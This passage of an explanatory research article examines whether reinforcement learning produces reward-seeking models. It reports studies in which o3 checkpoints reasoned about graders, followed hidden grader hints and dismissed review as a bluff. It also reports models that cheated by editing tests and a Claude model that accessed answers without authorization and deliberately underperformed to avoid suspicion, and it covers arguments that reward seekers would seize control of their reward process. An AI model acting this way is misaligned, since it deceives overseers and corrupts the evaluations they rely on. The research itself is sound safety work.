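Normalization makes it harder for thoughts about reward to spread by accident. Without a baseline, positive rewards can strengthen anything in a batch, including a stray thought about the grader. After centering, a thought that appears in every output of a group gets almost no net reinforcement. A thought is strengthened only if the outputs that contain it score higher than those that don't. Whether training produces reward-seeking then depends largely on whether thinking about reward helps a model get it.

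Whitening also removes the level of the reward from the update, so the update can't teach a model whether its scores are high or low in absolute terms. A raw-score seeker would have to learn what counts as a high score elsewhere, such as from pretraining text or from scores that appear during a task. A test program might report that 9 of 10 tests passed, but it wouldn't report a whitened advantage. So the raw score is probably the easier concept to learn, even though the update is computed from the advantage.

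### Acting on an estimate

An agent can pursue something it never observes. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent doesn't perceive its reward but can estimate it at any time by running an experiment, which may be costly. It also proves a bound on how much the agent loses while learning.

A language model can form such an estimate from what it knows about training. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in reply to Turner that once a system understands the world well, "choose actions that I expect to be rewarded" will tend to beat "try to complete the task", so training will favour it over time. The two policies differ whenever the grader is imperfect. If a grader never checks a program's speed, for example, an agent that cares about the task will still spend effort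 on speed, while an agent that cares about the grader will spend that effort on something the grader checks.

Christiano thought an agent was unlikely to learn to want task completion instead of reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice, an extremely strong condition. Another participant replied that if task completion and reward coincide in the first examples an agent sees, it might come to want either or both. In a separate exchange, Christiano conceded that explicitly pursuing reward might not score much better than following a mixture of rules of thumb. In that case we can't confidently predict which of these training will produce.

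### When would reward-seeking beat narrower habits?

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study this competition. It divides the rollouts in each training environment into two types. A share $p$ of them reason about how to get reward and earn $s_R$ on average. The others rely on habits specific to that environment and earn $s_L$ on average. The expected reward is

$$J=p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L$$

If a sigmoid of one adjustable number sets $p$, the gradient for that number is

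$$p\,(1-p)\,(s_R-s_L)$$

Reward-seeking therefore spreads slowly while it is rare. If it earns 0.3 more than the local habits, the gradient is about 25 times as large when $p$ is 50% as when $p$ is 1%. Meanwhile, training improves the local habits. If they come to earn as much as reward-seeking while it is still rare, reward-seeking never takes over.

Whether training produces reward-seeking or local habits can depend on the number of environments. Suppose that learning to reason about reward in one environment carries over to the others, but learning a local habit doesn't. Adding environments then speeds up the growth of reward-seeking but not of any local habit. With enough environments, reward-seeking prevails, and the rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in similarity and difficulty showed the same pattern.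 According to the article, the details shouldn't be taken seriously, because the model makes several unrealistic assumptions and nobody has tested it on real training runs.

Adding a constant to $s_R$ and $s_L$ leaves the gap between them unchanged, so centering doesn't affect the result. If rollouts are isolated and rewards are only centered, a raw-score seeker and a relative-score seeker of equal ability write equally good answers, so $s_R = s_L$ and training doesn't favor either goal. The starting share of each would then matter most. Text about AI often describes systems that want high reward and probably seldom describes systems that want to beat the rest of their batch, which would give raw-score seeking a head start. People do write a great deal about outdoing rivals, though, so relative-score seeking wouldn't start from nothing. If rollouts could lower one another's scores, the relative-score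 seeker would have the advantage in training.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also finds that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first. Redwood Research argues that reward isn't special among the things a fitness-seeker might pursue. If both are right, we shouldn't assume that a model that cares about its training signal cares about the reward in particular.

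### Does it matter which "reward" a model wants?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in an online exchange with Christiano that reward is a hard goal to learn because it is an abstract concept that policies don't observe directly. He also argued that it doesn't apply outside training, and that even within training its meaning depends on the algorithm.

Christiano doubted that reward is such an unnatural concept, since people want other things they never observe, such as a legacy after their death. He agreed that the meaning of reward depends on the algorithm, but argued that under almost every definition, a capable agent that wanted reward could get more of it by taking control of the process that produces it.

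Ngo offered interpretations that might not lead an agent to hold on to power. An agent that wanted to impress its critic might rewrite the critic to give high scores and then stop. One that wanted the largest possible share of the available reward might change the training algorithm so that only one step counted, get a perfect reward for that step and stop. Christiano replied that both agents still seize control at some point. If developers then trained the agent not to do that, they might get an agent that seizes control and keeps it.

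Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about the position of zero. Ngo argued that an agent that wants reward should try to get its work included in the training data when developers don't plan to train on it. It would have no reason to if its rewards were below zero, but where zero lies is arbitrary. Christiano answered that an agent that gave up reward to get into the training data would get a lower score there, so training would discourage this. The agent should instead learn to maximize its reward on the assumption that its work will be used. That assumption removes the problem for a raw-score seeker, because the seeker never compares being scored with not being scored. A relative-score seeker has a natural zero, the average of its batch or group.

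Christiano's main question has the same answer whether an agent seeks raw or relative scores, since either agent would gain from controlling its rewards. The difference matters when an agent hasn't taken control and a developer wants to bargain with it or relies on copies of it to monitor each other. A guaranteed reward might nearly satisfy a raw-score seeker but would be worth nothing to a relative-score seeker, and the two have different reasons to help or harm other copies.

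### What o3 wrote about its graders

Several recent studies bear on whether real models pursue reward at all. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) examined checkpoints, saved copies of a model at different points in training, from a stretch of reinforcement learning in o3's development that focused on capabilities and preceded any safety training. They looked for *metagaming*, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model was given.

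The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

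Incentives did affect how often the model remarked on being evaluated. In one test, researchers told it that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and these remarks became more common over training. They did not become more common when researchers told it that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment.

By the time OpenAI released o3, metagaming in the log test had fallen from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. In an impossible coding task, it had fallen only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model stopped reasoning this way in the log test or only stopped writing it down.

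One passage reads, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." That fits a model seeking a high raw score slightly better than one seeking a high standing, as does the model's talk of wanting to "pass", which suggests a fixed standard. The model also came to use the word "scoreboard" for outside oversight. That might suggest a ranking, but the researchers found that the meanings of such words shifted during training. None of these tests gave the model a choice between a higher score and a higher standing, so they don't show which of the two it wanted, if either.

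*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests checkpoints from the same training more directly. The prompt asks for a number, for example an odd one, and a block of metadata suggests that the grader rewards the opposite. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It did so when the label was "reward" and, increasingly over training, when it was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss". The model therefore distinguished measures where higher is better from those where lower is better, rather than following every conspicuous hint.

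The late checkpoint also worked hard to find the hint. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be difficult to read, the checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone. It sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers told it that this would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

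Both kinds of seeker would do all of this. The hint shows which answer scores well, and the model can't affect any other rollout, so the action that raises its score also raises its standing relative to the others.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its action. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, instead changed what models believe about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed.

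They trained models further on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company memos, that described what different authorities prefer. They didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognize such a prompt as a test. Their first attempts, which changed the model's beliefs about one authority at a time, failed. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, assumed the leadership would agree, and adopted the style.

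The final method gives two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a certain feature, such as double quotation marks, and that another authority wants the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses the feature in a share $q_1$ of its answers and the second copy in a share $q_2$, the measure is the gap in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}-\ln\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}$$

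A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers first tried the method on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, making 36 copies of each. On average across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed little.

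In another experiment the conflict was between honesty and finishing a task. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
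|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A test with falsified logs gave a similar pattern. This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted, at least in these settings. The evidence that reinforcement learning generally has this effect is weaker, because all four checkpoints come from a single training run.

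Models that had learned to cheat gave further evidence. Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* appears to describe the same project, which included environments built to encourage many different ways of cheating. The difference between copies with opposite beliefs about the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models had probably learned something broader than a few specific ways to cheat.

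These results count against the strongest form of Turner's argument, since the models used a belief about reward to choose what to do. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The results also don't distinguish raw-score seeking from relative-score seeking, because the documents describe what the grader rewards in any output. A relative-score seeker would adopt the rewarded style too, since an output without it would score lower than outputs that had it.

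Developers could adapt the method to tell the two goals apart. They could train one copy of the model to believe that one action raises its own score a little and another raises every rollout's score a lot, and train a second copy to believe the reverse. A raw-score seeker would choose the action it believed would raise every rollout's score, and a relative-score seeker would choose the other. Nobody appears to have tried this.

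### Signs of grader awareness inside Claude

Højmark and colleagues review evidence from Anthropic that a model may think about its grader without mentioning it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In another case, an earlier Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. Neither kind of seeker would give up score like this unless it expected a perfect score to bring a penalty.

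Anthropic also ran an experiment on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, described in system card excerpts quoted in the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers found directions in the model's activations that correspond to awareness of a grader, then pushed the activations the opposite way. Behaviours that the researchers believed graders encouraged became less common and the model's reward fell, so the representations helped cause the behaviour. But the effects were mostly superficial, such as changes in style and presentation, and most of the time the awareness looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work.

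The experiment can't distinguish the two goals, because awareness of a grader would help a model pursue either one. To do so with this method, researchers would need to find a representation of how other outputs are likely to score and test whether changing it alters the model's behavior.

### Reflexes or pursuit?

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex is a habit that paid off in training and persists where it no longer does. The essay's example is a model that overstates its success. The model readily agrees that the user dislikes this, but keeps doing it. A model pursuing the approval of the user, or of a judge standing in for the user, should change its behaviour. The essay argues that much of the misbehaviour in everyday use looks like reflex.

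In the discussion, a researcher on the metagaming study objected that the experiments with contrasting beliefs show models adapting to what they think the grader wants. The essay's author already accepted this, so they disagree mainly about how much this adaptation explains a model's behaviour outside training-like tasks. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in only some settings.

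Turner's account fits reflexes well, and normalization affects how they form. Centering reinforces a habit only while some outputs in the group lack it, so training stops strengthening a habit once every output has it. Training also doesn't weaken the habit unless an output without it scores higher. A model that almost never tried anything but overstating its success could therefore keep doing so through much more training, even if overstating no longer earned any reward.
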